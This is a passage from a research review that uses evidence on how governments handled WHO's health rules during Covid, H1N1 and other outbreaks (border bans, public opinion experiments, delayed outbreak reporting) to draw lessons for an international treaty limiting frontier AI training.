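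To test this on Covid, Worsnop and colleagues counted how many states imposed their first border restriction on each of the 85 days from 1 January 2020. They dated each restriction by its announcement where possible. They excluded the Schengen countries, which decide together and so are not independent observations, and Nicaragua, for which they found no source. They compared the three days after the PHEIC declaration, and the three days after the pandemic announcement of 11 March, with all the other days. They used negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary more widely than a simple random process would produce, and controlled for daily changes in reported cases worldwide and in the number of news articles about the disease.

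In the three days after the PHEIC declaration, states adopted new restrictions at 9.55 times the rate of other days, all else equal. After the pandemic announcement, the rate was 4.85 times as high. In simulations, about fourteen more states a day adopted restrictions after the PHEIC declaration, and about seven more after the pandemic announcement. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors that imply 95 percent intervals of roughly 3 to 31 for the first multiplier and 1.5 to 16 for the second. Quarantine is only arguably a border restriction, since it delays travellers after they arrive and some governments merely recommended it. Excluding it made both multipliers slightly larger.

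Worsnop and colleagues also tested about twenty other dates, including the lockdown of Wuhan, the surge of cases in Italy and Iran, and the European Union's vote to ban outside travellers. Only WHO's travel advice of 27 January had a similar association, and that disappeared when they shortened the window from three days to two.

The study also compared the days just before and just after each alarm, treating the exact dates as close to accidental. WHO's expert committee had split on 22 and 23 January over whether to recommend a declaration, so the alarm could easily have come a week earlier. In windows of two to five days, more states acted after each alarm than before it. The study ran the same comparison for every day from 20 January, and only 29 January still stood out in the narrowest window, probably because that window included the first day after the declaration.

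These checks rule out a steady drift toward closure as the whole explanation, but they cannot separate the effect of WHO's announcements from that of other news that arrived within hours of them. The United States announced its ban on most foreign travellers from China on 31 January, one day after the PHEIC declaration, and its ban on travel from most of Europe on 11 March, the same day as the pandemic announcement. Worsnop and colleagues did not include either ban among the other events they tested, so a government that was following the United States would appear in their data to be reacting to WHO.

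Several governments cited WHO's declaration when they announced bans, including Japan, the United States, and Antigua and Barbuda, which closed its borders to travellers from China "in light of the declaration". But a government that had already decided to close its border also had good reason to cite WHO as justification. Worsnop and colleagues concede that some leaders may have used the declaration as an excuse, while others may have sincerely believed that a ban was the right response to it.

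The study also has no comparison group, because every state received each alarm at the same time. Since every state had closed by late March, the alarms could at most have affected when a government acted. The data cannot show how much longer a given state would have waited without them.

A WHO emergency declaration does not always lead to restrictions. After WHO declared an emergency over the Zika virus in 2016, few states restricted trade or travel. A declaration seems to matter when people are already afraid and border measures look protective. Those conditions held for Ebola and Covid, but much less for Zika, which mosquitoes carry.

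### Which governments acted

The timing study does not show which states acted at each alarm. For H1N1, Worsnop examined this by combining two characteristics of each country, the strength of its health system and its level of democracy. Worsnop classified a health system as strong if the country's laboratories could diagnose influenza A, which was the case in 86 of 193 states. The measure of democracy was the Polity index, which runs from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic).

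Democracy had no clear effect by itself, and a weak health system made a state more likely to impose a trade or travel barrier only if the state scored 4 or higher on the democracy index. At a score of 7, a state with a weak system was 28 percentage points more likely to impose one than a state with a strong system. The estimated chance was 38 percent for El Salvador, which had a weak system, and 10 percent for Colombia, which had a strong one. Weak-system democracies also imposed barriers sooner, at 5.1 times the daily rate of strong-system democracies.

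Worsnop explains such bans as political cover. An elected government that doubts it could cope with an outbreak wants a quick, visible measure it can point to later. Jordan banned fresh pork from the United States and publicised the ban at home, but the little American pork it had imported the year before was all frozen or heat-treated, which the ban did not cover. A Jordanian official attributed the measure to "public pressure and fear". Colombia, which had a strong health system, considered a ban and dropped it after its pork industry objected.

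The laboratory test is a limited measure of a health system, and the result depends partly on using it. When Worsnop used health spending instead, the finding for democracies held, but among more autocratic states, those that spent more were more likely to impose barriers. Most of the 47 cases were also pork bans, which cost most governments little. The study is still useful on enforcement, because the United States was the main target. Countries that depended on American trade or economic aid were as likely as others to impose barriers, and those that received more American military aid were more likely to. The United States did little more than warn governments to remove the bans.

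Nationalist governments restricted their borders sooner than others in 2020. In December 2019, before anyone had reported a Covid case, experts for the Varieties of Democracy project rated how far each government used nationalist ideology to justify its rule. A government at the 75th percentile of that rating was 18.5 percentage points more likely to impose a border restriction by the end of February than one at the 25th, after adjustment for wealth, government effectiveness, distance from Wuhan, air traffic and several other factors. On any given day it was 2.3 times as likely to impose one, while a state close to China was 2.8 times as likely as one far away.

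Nationalist governments were also slower to impose measures at home after restricting their borders. On any given day after closing, they were about 40 percent less likely to issue a stay-at-home order. If fear of the virus had been their only motive for closing borders quickly, they should have been quick to protect people at home too. Vulnerability does not explain much of the early closures either. Richer states were more likely to close early, and there was no clear difference between states with high and low scores for outbreak preparedness. However, the ratings are expert judgements, and a correlation across 196 states cannot show why any one government acted as it did.

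The United States, which was among the quarter of countries with the highest nationalism ratings, fits the pattern. On 24 January Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's infectious disease institute, said officials were not even considering a travel restriction on China. A week later President Trump imposed one. About 55 countries had acted earlier and 126 acted later. As in Oman, the health officials who dealt with the international rule did not make the decision.

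China, the other state that would matter most for an AI limit, ignored WHO's advice in 2009. It suspended flights to Mexico, imposed broad quarantine and banned pork from affected countries. Worsnop cites a Chinese scholar who says the government cared more about appearing to be in charge than about the evidence. Worsnop adds that the government gained legitimacy just before the twentieth anniversary of the Tiananmen crackdown. So both governments, one democratic and one not, have set the advice aside at least once for reasons that look largely domestic.

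Grépin and colleagues found that almost 80 percent of low-income countries had fully closed a border by the end of 2020, compared with about 40 percent of high-income ones. Low-income countries were also slower to introduce testing for travellers, which requires laboratories. So weak capacity did affect how governments acted in 2020, by leaving them with fewer alternatives to closure.

Kenwick and Simmons (2020) suggest a different domestic cause. They argue that governments fall back on existing routines, so states that had invested heavily in border security before the pandemic applied stricter controls during its first six months. That may be right about overall strictness, but it does not help explain who closed first, since earlier investment is weakly associated with imposing first restrictions later.

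The evidence that countries copied each other's restrictions is mixed. Sebhatu and colleagues (2020) found that rich countries' Covid policies depended heavily on what other countries had already done, and that strong democracies were slower to act but more likely to follow their neighbours. That study covered Covid restrictions in general, not border closures specifically. The evidence that countries followed their neighbours on border measures is weaker. In 2009, the share of neighbours with barriers had no clear effect on when a state imposed its own, and in early 2020 a larger share was associated with slower adoption.

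Governments may have copied states outside their own region, which a regional measure would miss. In the last week of February hardly any state had travel measures aimed specifically at Italy, Iran or South Korea, and within three weeks about 60 percent did. Case numbers in those countries were climbing at the same time, so governments could have been copying each other or reacting to the same news. Europe is the clearest case of states moving together, but the Schengen visa suspension and the European Union's entry ban in March were joint decisions.

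### Whether the restrictions were a breach

Every government went against WHO's advice, but lawyers have never agreed on how many broke the treaty. *Revisiting the Legality of Travel Restrictions under International Law during COVID-19* (Forman and Habibi, 2022) sets out both sides of the dispute. In early 2020, Forman, Habibi and 14 other scholars of global health law argued that many of the restrictions violated the IHR, because neither scientific evidence nor WHO's advice supported them and governments could have used less harmful measures such as contact tracing. They also argued that the restrictions threatened human rights because they could single out migrants and ethnic minorities.

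Other lawyers read Article 43 as leaving states more room. Some pointed to the sovereign rights that the treaty recognises elsewhere. Others said that nobody should assume every restriction was unlawful in an unprecedented situation, and that much depended on how a government had designed its measure and whether a gentler one was feasible. A poor country with few laboratories might justify a flight ban that a rich one could not. On this view, a ban based on passports is always suspect because nationality is a poor guide to exposure to a virus, and a ban on travel from one country gets harder to defend once other countries report as many cases.

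Later research shifted the scientific view but did not fully support either side. Forman and Habibi cite estimates that China's lockdown of Wuhan and its surroundings prevented about 77 percent of potential exported cases from leaving the country. A review of 62 studies found that limits on cross-border travel had varied benefits and delayed outbreaks by up to 85 days, but rated the evidence as weak. Another review, of 29 studies from the early phase of the pandemic, concluded that travel measures were unlikely to change the course of an outbreak without measures at home as well. Timing also mattered. One modelling study estimated that imported cases made up more than a tenth of new infections in many countries in May 2020, but a far smaller share by September.

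A government that closed early and used the time to prepare has a reasonable defence in hindsight. That defence fits nationalist governments badly, since they closed early but were slow to act at home. Forman and Habibi also point out that Article 43 does not list public opinion among the grounds for a measure. A government that closed its border purely for political cover would therefore have broken the rule, but an outsider would struggle to prove the motive.

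WHO's advice also changed. On 11 February 2020 it repeated its recommendation against restrictions but said they might be justified on public health grounds early in an outbreak, if they were short and governments reviewed them regularly. On 29 February it again advised against them and explained in more detail when they might help, for example in places with few international connections and a limited capacity to respond. By July 2020 it was advising governments to be careful about lifting restrictions, and a year later it told countries that could not cope with new variants to consider stricter ones for a limited time. After 29 February it is difficult to say which restrictions went against WHO's advice, so the February count is a fairer measure of how far countries disregarded it than the universal figure for March.

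WHO returned to its earlier advice against travel bans when Omicron emerged. On 26 November 2021, the day after South African scientists reported the variant, WHO labelled it a variant of concern. Governments began to ban travel from southern Africa within hours, and over 30 countries had done so within days. The sequence resembles that of January 2020, despite almost two years of experience in between.

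The one clear-cut duty in Article 43 is to inform WHO of measures and give reasons for them, and the evidence on whether governments did so is contradictory. Worsnop and colleagues cite a WHO report that two-thirds of countries had not officially notified it of their measures as of 7 February 2020, and conclude that many of these measures were probably unlawful for that reason alone. But *Legal compliance is not enough*, by Worsnop, Kamradt-Scott and colleagues, cites a later WHO report that most countries that imposed restrictions did supply their reasons, at least for early measures. The reports may describe different dates. If so, many governments complied late rather than defecting. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without access to the filings.

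*Legal compliance is not enough* proposes instead judging governments by the treaty's purpose of controlling disease without unnecessary interference with travel and trade. By that standard, Paraguay's suspension of visas for Chinese citizens looks like a breach, because it was based on nationality rather than travel history. So does the American ban on travel from continental Europe, which at first exempted the United Kingdom even though Britain had similar travel links and a similar outbreak. But the approach needs evidence about what each measure achieved, which the paper acknowledges is weak.

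Legal findings against individual states are rare. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* cites a non-binding one by the scholars Tejpar and Hoffman, who judged that Canada's visa restrictions during the Ebola outbreak were a violation.

### Which drivers carry over

No study has tested any of these drivers on an AI agreement, so what follows is inference. A body that monitored an AI limit could warn about the danger of the technology or about a member's conduct. A warning that AI had become more dangerous would probably help the limit, because fear of AI, unlike fear of a virus from abroad, is a reason to keep the rule.

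A warning that a member appeared to be training a forbidden model would resemble WHO's alarm much more closely. Every other government would learn that it was exposed and, if the agreement provided no response, would have to find its own. The obvious response is to resume training. Under the kind of agreement Finke assumes, which depends on reputation, this driver would very likely apply to AI as well. The penalties in the draft by Scher and colleagues might give a frightened government a reason to wait, though the American response to the pork bans of 2009 suggests that even a powerful state may not bother to punish small breaches.

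Worsnop and colleagues reject hiding or playing down outbreaks. They recommend that WHO pair its warnings with ways to deter governments from ignoring its advice, such as tracking border policies, questioning governments' justifications and criticising them in public. Members of an agreement to limit AI could decide, before an alarm frightens their cabinets, what will happen in the days after one. They might, for instance, commit to an inspection within a fixed number of days and promise not to resume training until the inspectors report.

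Imitation would work differently in an AI agreement built around the United States and China. In 2020 a small country could follow dozens of others in closing its border, and one more closure made little difference. The United States and China would instead react to each other, and judging by the race models, a single known breach could end restraint. Imitation would matter more for the other members, such as European states or Gulf monarchies with money for data centres. If the clustering of closures in early 2020 came partly from governments following Washington, an American departure from an AI limit could lead many of these members to leave too, even those that could not build a frontier model themselves.

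An action gives a government political cover only if the public knows about it, which affects both whether a government would break an AI limit and how. Jordan's pork ban was worth having only because the public knew about it. A secret training run gives a leader no such cover, but announcing withdrawal from a treaty that helps a rival might give a good deal. A government that breaks the limit for domestic reasons is therefore more likely to leave the treaty openly than to cheat. Inspections make cheating harder but would do little to prevent withdrawal, so sanctions for leaving would help more.

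Nationalism would probably push governments to break AI limits, as it pushed them to close borders. Both actions let a government present a foreign country as the threat and itself as the protector. The link may be weaker for AI, because border closures drew part of their appeal from an old association between foreigners and disease. The 18.5-point effect is also an average across nearly 200 states, while an AI limit depends on who governs two countries, and one of those governments can change at an election.

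Export controls on chips may be the AI counterpart of border routines. Governments that already have the staff and legal powers to withhold hardware from a rival may use them before they try joint inspections, but this is little more than a guess because the border evidence is itself weak.

A change like the one in WHO's advice would be harder to avoid in AI than it was in health, because any ceiling on training will be partly a guess, and the body that sets it will revise it as researchers learn more. If that body raises the ceiling, the first government to break the old one can claim that it was right, as governments that closed their borders early in 2020 can now do. The other members would then find it harder to punish the next breach.

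Early compliance with an AI limit would also be weak evidence that the limit will last. Three-quarters of states followed WHO's advice in 2009, when for most governments that only meant continuing to import pork. Complying with an AI limit would be similarly easy if the ceiling were well above what members wanted to train anyway. That compliance would be little help in predicting what a government would do when it believed that one more training run could decide its security.

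## Surveys and experiments on public opinion

The studies of border restrictions treat public fear as a reason for governments to act, but they only observe what governments do. Worsnop's explanation of the 2009 pork bans, for example, assumes that people demand barriers when they doubt their own health system, but counting bans cannot show whether voters think that way.

A survey experiment can show how a piece of information would change people's opinions if they received it. Researchers write several versions of a story, give each respondent one at random and then ask everyone the same question. Chance alone decides who reads which version, so a clear difference in the average answers must come from the difference in the text. The experiment doesn't show whether people would hear the information outside the experiment, or whether their government would respond.

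### Support for border closures

The main experiment on border closures is *No Entry in a Pandemic*, by Kobayashi, Cilizoglu and colleagues (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2024). In late 2020 they recruited 1,599 people in the United Kingdom and 1,625 in the United States through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take surveys. The participants were younger and more left-leaning than the public, so the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this.

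Respondents imagined living in Cascara, an invented democracy with 300 cases of a new virus, next to a country with a worse outbreak. The neighbour had between 500 and 19,000 cases, depending on the version, and Cascara's medical system was either "world-class" or "poor". Some versions left out WHO's advice, some said that WHO recommended against restrictions, and some added that Cascara had ratified the IHR and agreed to follow WHO's recommendations. Respondents then chose one of six policies, ranging from leaving every border open to closing them all to the whole world.

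| Change to the story | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| More cases in the neighbouring country | No clear change | Somewhat more support for closure |
| "World-class" instead of "poor" medical system | No clear change | No clear change |
| WHO advises against closure | 13 points more for open borders | 11 points more for open borders |
| WHO's advice plus Cascara's treaty promise | 23 points more for open borders | 20 points more for open borders |

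The second row contradicts the assumption behind Worsnop's explanation, but not necessarily the pattern Worsnop found. A government with weak hospitals may want a ban as political cover even if its voters never connect the ban with the state of the hospitals.

WHO's advice had about the same effect in both countries, although the American president had publicly questioned WHO's integrity. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the treaty promise added to the effect because governments had made it in calmer times, so people took it as a sign that open borders were sensible. Law alone may have less effect, since in another study they cite, telling people that restrictions on foreigners were unconstitutional did not change their views. Kobayashi and colleagues' own experiment varied the possible harm from the disease but not from closing borders, so it cannot show whether learning about the harm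 of closure would change people's minds.

Most respondents who read about both WHO's advice and the treaty still wanted to close at least one border. Across all versions of the WHO passage, only 16 percent of respondents in each country wanted every border open. If equal numbers read each version, the estimates imply that about 4 percent of British respondents wanted open borders when they read nothing about WHO, and about 27 percent when they read about both the advice and the treaty. The American figures are about 6 and 26 percent. Better publicity for the advice and the treaty might have led governments to close fewer borders in 2020, but it probably would not have kept borders open.

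### Why the advice went unused

Most people probably never heard WHO's advice on borders. Kobayashi and colleagues searched coverage from the first six months of the pandemic in 66 newspapers from English-speaking countries. Articles that discussed borders and mentioned WHO made up at most about 0.6 percent of any newspaper's Covid coverage. They conclude that border closures were popular partly because voters lacked information, and not only because they were afraid.

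Canada is a difficult case for that conclusion, because its government defended the advice in public. *Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic* (Reddy, Mithani and colleagues, 2021) analysed 62 articles that three national newspapers published between January and May 2020. In them, the health minister called border measures "highly ineffective", and the chief public health officer said Canada would be "called to account" if it departed from the IHR. Most of the articles were neutral in tone, but the dominant theme was that Canada should have restricted travel earlier. Some provincial premiers argued that the delay was spreading the virus. Canada closed its borders to most international travellers on 18 March.

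If a government prefers to ignore WHO's advice, an opposition party could publicise it. Kobayashi and Heinrich (2025), in *Domestic Opposition as Messengers for International Organizations*, tested the effect of this on about 3,000 people in each of the same two countries. Respondents read a news story in which a future government was planning a travel ban during a flu pandemic. The story named real parties, with the one in power chosen at random. The opposition either welcomed or criticised the ban, and the story either mentioned WHO's advice against bans or left it out.

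Support for the ban was about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers varied) lower when people read that the opposition criticized it than when they read that the opposition welcomed it. Citing WHO lowered support by about another quarter. Both effects were modest, and large majorities in both countries supported a ban. WHO's advice sometimes included the reason that bans disrupt deliveries, so some of its effect may have come from that reason rather than from WHO's authority.

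Criticising the ban could also damage the opposition. In the United Kingdom, the government's lead in public confidence was larger when the opposition criticised the ban than when it welcomed it, and citing WHO did not clearly reduce that lead. The effect in the United States was in the same direction but too small to distinguish from chance. In follow-up experiments in the United Kingdom, criticising the ban hurt the opposition about as much when the government doubted the ban, and when the disease was Ebola instead of flu.

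An opposition party that wants votes has little reason to defend open borders and may do better by demanding closure. In Zimbabwe, Reddy and colleagues note, the main opposition party attacked the government for not restricting Chinese travellers. Newspapers have little reason to cover advice that readers aren't looking for. WHO depends on its members for money, and during Covid it did not publicly criticise any country by name for ignoring its guidance. Good advice can therefore go unused even when it would persuade some voters, because the people able to spread it have little to gain.

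Both experiments used hypothetical outbreaks and online volunteers in two rich countries, and neither measured what a government did in response. Kobayashi and Heinrich are considering a study in South Africa or Kenya, where the WHO is more prominent in the news and party loyalties are weaker.

### Worry about AI and support for a limit

American polls show widespread worry about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. Majorities of Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) chose "too fast". In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human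 survival.

Neither figure shows how many people would accept a limit that required sacrifices. The Quinnipiac poll came closer to measuring this, with 86 percent saying AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But people who already think AI is moving too fast would hardly see slower development as a sacrifice. When the poll offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47 percent chose slowing down and only 30 percent chose stopping development of powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it.

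The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would stop training at the frontier, because its ceiling is below the scale of dozens of existing models. The 30 percent is therefore a better guide to its initial support than the 86 percent, though still a rough one, because the question was about American companies and the treaty would also bind China. Support also depends on what the question proposes, since a short pause with an end date is a smaller commitment than an open-ended halt. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which about 60 percent supported the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

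### When the question names China or an economic cost

Americans want their country to lead in AI and to keep AI safe, so poll results depend on whether the questions make them choose. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a race for dominance. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June, and only 22 percent said it was not too important or not at all important for the United States to be the world leader in AI.

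Americans seem to support AI regulation even when it conflicts with staying ahead of other countries. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that a majority of American voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter AI rules even if the country might lose its lead. Similarly, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in an AP-NORC poll rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important for the government, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

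These questions ask about American rules that China would not have to follow, which in one respect is a harder choice than a treaty would present. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* points out that almost nobody who campaigns for a pause wants the United States to stop alone, and that the activist group Pause AI asks for a treaty that China would also have to sign. A voter who would accept strict rules at the risk of falling behind should find it easier to accept a limit that also applies to China, provided the voter believes that China will comply. Mistrust of China could remove that advantage, and support for stricter rules is weak evidence of how much mistrust there is.

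The economic cost of a limit on AI might reduce public support for it less than competition with a rival would. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority, roughly as many as wanted human control of AI. A truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. For voters like him, a limit could look like protection for their income. But most adults also rated economic growth as highly important, and a limit could lose some of their support if it visibly took away jobs or savings. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a 2019 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, used a survey experiment to test arguments about an AI arms race and concluded that anyone warning the public about such a race has to explain the policy trade-offs.

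Finke describes the data on public support for limiting AI as sparse in most other countries. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international AI regulation to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. So neither public in the two countries whose participation matters most preferred an international approach. Both might still accept a limit, since national rules can also be strict. Respondents who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety over innovation, while those with internationalist attitudes had a stronger preference for international rules. Voters who fear AI but distrust foreign governments may therefore want strict national laws and no treaty.

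### Which way fear would push

Public fear pushed governments to break the rule on borders in 2020, but it should push them to accept an AI limit, because the limit is itself the protective measure. Experts who recommended the limit would be telling people something they already found plausible, whereas WHO had to argue against intuition. An opposition party that attacked a government for leaving the treaty would also be taking the popular position, and might avoid the damage Kobayashi and Heinrich found. No study has tested this for AI, but the American polls are consistent with it.

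The kind of AI harm people fear matters, however. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fear of autonomous agents is a reason to stop everyone from building them, but fear of misuse can become a reason to stay ahead if people have a hostile foreign government in mind.

Public fear also takes longer to produce a treaty than it took to close borders. A government can close an airport in a day on its own, but a joint limit requires its rival's agreement, and voters may turn to other problems before negotiations end. Leaders can also resist public pressure. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage, while 67 percent of adults disapprove of how he is handling AI. Roussel and colleagues caution that public concern does not necessarily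 change policy. Closing borders was an unusually easy way to respond to public opinion, so the speed of the 2020 response probably overstates what voter pressure could achieve on AI.

The direction could reverse again if Americans heard that China was secretly breaking the limit, because resuming their own training would then look like protection. Inspectors who asked the government to wait for their findings would then, like WHO, have to argue against intuition. The border experiments suggest their advice would persuade some people, and more if voters knew their country had promised to wait. But even after reading about both the advice and the promise, most respondents in those experiments chose the measure that looked protective.

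## Outbreak reporting: case histories and timing data

Voters have less influence on whether a government reports an outbreak than on whether it closes a border, because the public usually hasn't heard of the outbreak when officials decide whether to report it. A few officials make that decision in private, and they often have reasons to keep it private. Researchers have studied these decisions by reconstructing single outbreaks from documents and interviews, and by measuring reporting delays across many outbreaks.

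### Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

*COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, is a chronology based on published research, interviews, media reports and information from WHO and others. WHO convened the Panel at its members' request. The Panel also published a narrative account, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021). The other main source is an Associated Press investigation based on internal documents, emails, recordings and dozens of interviews, published in the Los Angeles Times as *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020). The Panel's work is the better guide to what officials announced and when, while the Associated Press investigation is better on what they knew beforehand.

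| Date | Inside China | What WHO and the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Early December 2019 | The first known patients fall ill in Wuhan | Nothing |
| 27 December | A hospital reports several cases of unexplained pneumonia to a district disease control office | Nothing |
| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends two urgent notices to hospitals | Copies of the notices circulate online |
| 31 December | | The commission publishes a bulletin describing 27 cases, and WHO's China office notices it |
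| 2–3 January 2020 | Government laboratories sequence the virus | Chinese officials brief WHO on 3 January |
| 5 January | | WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | Test kits reach facilities in Wuhan | A Chinese laboratory publishes the genome, and the authorities then release it |
| 13 January | | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | | National television confirms that the virus spreads between people |
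| 23 January | Wuhan locks down, with 581 reported cases and 17 deaths | WHO's expert committee ends its first meeting divided |
| 30 January | | WHO declares a PHEIC, with 98 cases in 18 other countries |

Nobody appears to have hidden anything for most of December. Pneumonia is common in winter, and doctors became suspicious only when patients did not respond to the usual treatments. They then sent samples to laboratories, and the Independent Panel credits them with acting quickly. About four weeks passed between the first known illnesses and the public bulletin. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* reports that China took 87 days to notify WHO of SARS, counting from the date to which it later traced the first case. Detection in 2019 was slow enough to let the virus spread, but it was much faster than in 2003 and did not breach Article 6.

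Fear of superiors affected what happened next. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates on 30 December about patients with a SARS-like illness. On 3 January the police made him sign a statement that he had spread false rumours. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020) also describes authorities disciplining people who spoke publicly. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, told state television on 27 January that a local official could release such information only with authorisation from above. That may describe the rules accurately, but it was also convenient for a mayor under attack. In February Beijing removed the Communist Party chiefs of Wuhan and its province, which placed the blame on local officials, as Beijing had reason to want.

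Local officials also made the most misleading public statements. Around 11 January the Wuhan health commission said there was no evidence of transmission between people. On the same day, an expert sent from Beijing said the spread was under control, according to *Comparing the Scope and Efficacy of COVID-19 Response Strategies in 16 Countries*. Investigators had concentrated on a seafood market where many patients had been exposed. But two later studies linked only 55 to 66 percent of early confirmed cases to the market, and the Independent Panel concludes that the virus was very likely spreading between people in December. Nobody has shown that the commission knew this when it issued the statement. It may have found mostly market cases because it was mainly looking for them.

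The evidence of deliberate withholding is strongest for the national authorities. According to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Officials Faced ‘Considerable Frustration’ With China’s Delays*, the Wuhan Institute of Virology had almost the whole genome on 2 January, and three government laboratories had sequenced the virus by 3 January. Health officials released a sequence only after another Chinese laboratory published one on a virology website on 11 January. CBS News, which carried the Associated Press findings, attributes the delay largely to strict controls on information and to competition within the Chinese health system. China then took at least two more weeks to give WHO the detailed case data it needed.

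Other findings also implicate officials in Beijing. Health officials there closed the laboratory of a scientist who had sequenced the virus as early as 6 January, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. In mid-January officials ordered preparations for a serious epidemic while playing down the danger in public, according to the Associated Press' *China Confronts COVID 19* (2021). A failure to pass information upward does not easily explain this, because the officials giving the orders already had the information.

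The delay in releasing the genome probably set testing back by about a week. WHO published its first test protocol on 13 January, two days after the sequence appeared, so laboratories abroad might have had one around 5 January if China had released the sequence on the 3rd. The effect of the delay in confirming human transmission is harder to estimate. Wuhan had few restrictions on movement before 23 January, and people were travelling widely within China and abroad.

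### What remains disputed

Accounts differ even on whether China reported the outbreak to WHO. *Comparing the Scope and Efficacy* says that the Chinese authorities informed WHO on 31 December. According to the Panel, WHO's China office noticed the bulletin that Wuhan had published, and WHO headquarters learned of the outbreak from news reports. WHO's timeline shows that WHO formally requested information on 1 January. Officials answered on 3 January, so the reply probably missed the 24-hour deadline by about a day.

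The more serious failure, withholding the genome, came after that reply. Article 6 requires a state to keep sending WHO timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed information after it notifies an event, including laboratory results where possible. A genome seems to count as a laboratory result, although the article does not mention genetic sequences and the Independent Panel calls some of the information-sharing requirements too vague. If the duty did cover the genome, withholding it was defection and not mere delay, because the laboratories and their supervisors knew what they had.

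China's government gave its own account in a white paper, *Fighting COVID-19: China in Action*. According to the summary in *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength*, the National Health Commission shared the genome with WHO on 12 January. That is compatible with the Associated Press findings if officials held the sequence for nine days. Wanting time to check the sequence is a weak explanation for such a delay, because three laboratories already had it and the official release came after someone else's. China also rejected criticism from outside reviewers. Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19* quotes China asking for a more objective and balanced assessment and describing its measures as a contribution to the world.

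WHO's public statements were no help in judging China's conduct. Throughout January WHO praised the speed and openness of China's response, while its officials complained in private that they were not getting the data they needed. WHO might have lost what access it had if it had criticised China. An international body that depends on a member's goodwill for information can't easily tell other members that the information is being withheld. The AI treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would give its technical body on-site inspectors. This should make the body less dependent on goodwill, but a government could still delay a visit or limit what inspectors see.

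Reviewers disagree on whether the rules were at fault. The IHR Review Committee, a group of 20 experts, judged the Regulations basically sound in its *Report of the Review Committee* (2021), published by WHO. WFPHA's *Functioning of the International Health Regulations During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) summarises the committee's view that states had applied them only partly, sometimes because officials did not know their duties and sometimes because they ignored them. The committee also found that WHO had not used all its authority. The Independent Panel thought the alert system itself was too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus. Events in Wuhan lend some support to both views. More detailed rules might have removed any doubt about whether the genome had to be shared, but a clearer article would probably not have changed the behaviour of officials who were ready to close a colleague's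 laboratory.

### South Africa and Tanzania

South Africa's scientists, by contrast, announced the Omicron variant within days of recognising it, and travel bans followed in November 2021. Meier, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2022), in *Travel restrictions and variants of concern*, point out that some bans also covered neighbouring countries, even after evidence showed that the variant had spread well beyond the region. Dutch laboratories later found it in samples taken before the South African announcement. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at genetic sequencing.

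Meier and colleagues include several of the lawyers who argued in February 2020 that travel bans violated the IHR. By 2022 they accepted that such restrictions can meet the conditions in Article 43, but they still saw the Omicron bans as largely political. Even a lawful ban can discourage the next report, because the reporting country loses tourists whether or not the ban has a scientific justification.

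South Africa may have been open about Omicron because its sequencing network included university scientists who were used to publishing, or because laboratories abroad would soon have found the variant anyway. In the reporting model, the prospect of detection abroad puts the chance of discovery (p) close to 1, and a government that expects discovery loses little by reporting first. The case therefore shows that a state may report despite a heavy penalty, but not that states with weaker scientific institutions would do the same.

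Tanzania's government stopped publishing national case figures at the end of April 2020, when the count stood at about 500. In early May President John Magufuli claimed that samples from a goat and a papaya had tested positive, and the government suspended the head of the national laboratory. In June he declared the country free of the virus. Tanzania reopened to tourists, and in February 2021 WHO's Director-General was still asking it to share data. Magufuli died the following month. His successor, Samia Suluhu Hassan, appointed a committee of experts on the disease, and Tanzania resumed publishing figures later that year.

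Tanzania's decision to stop reporting cases appears to have come from the president's own views and a wish to keep the economy open, and it ended when a new president took over. Lack of capacity doesn't explain the decision well, because Tanzania had been counting cases. Neither does fear of foreign bans, because Kenya closed its border to most travellers from Tanzania in May 2020 even though Tanzania was no longer reporting any cases. Estimating how many cases went unreported would require independent data such as excess deaths.

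These cases, and three earlier ones that *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* describes, raise the question of whether honest reporting gives a state any protection.

| Outbreak | Reporting by the affected state | Response of other states |
|---|---|---|
| SARS, China, 2003 | Late | 110 countries restricted travel at the peak |
| H1N1, Mexico, 2009 | Prompt | 20 countries banned Mexican pork |
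| Ebola, West Africa, 2014 | Late, because surveillance was weak | Travel bans, some on African countries with no cases |
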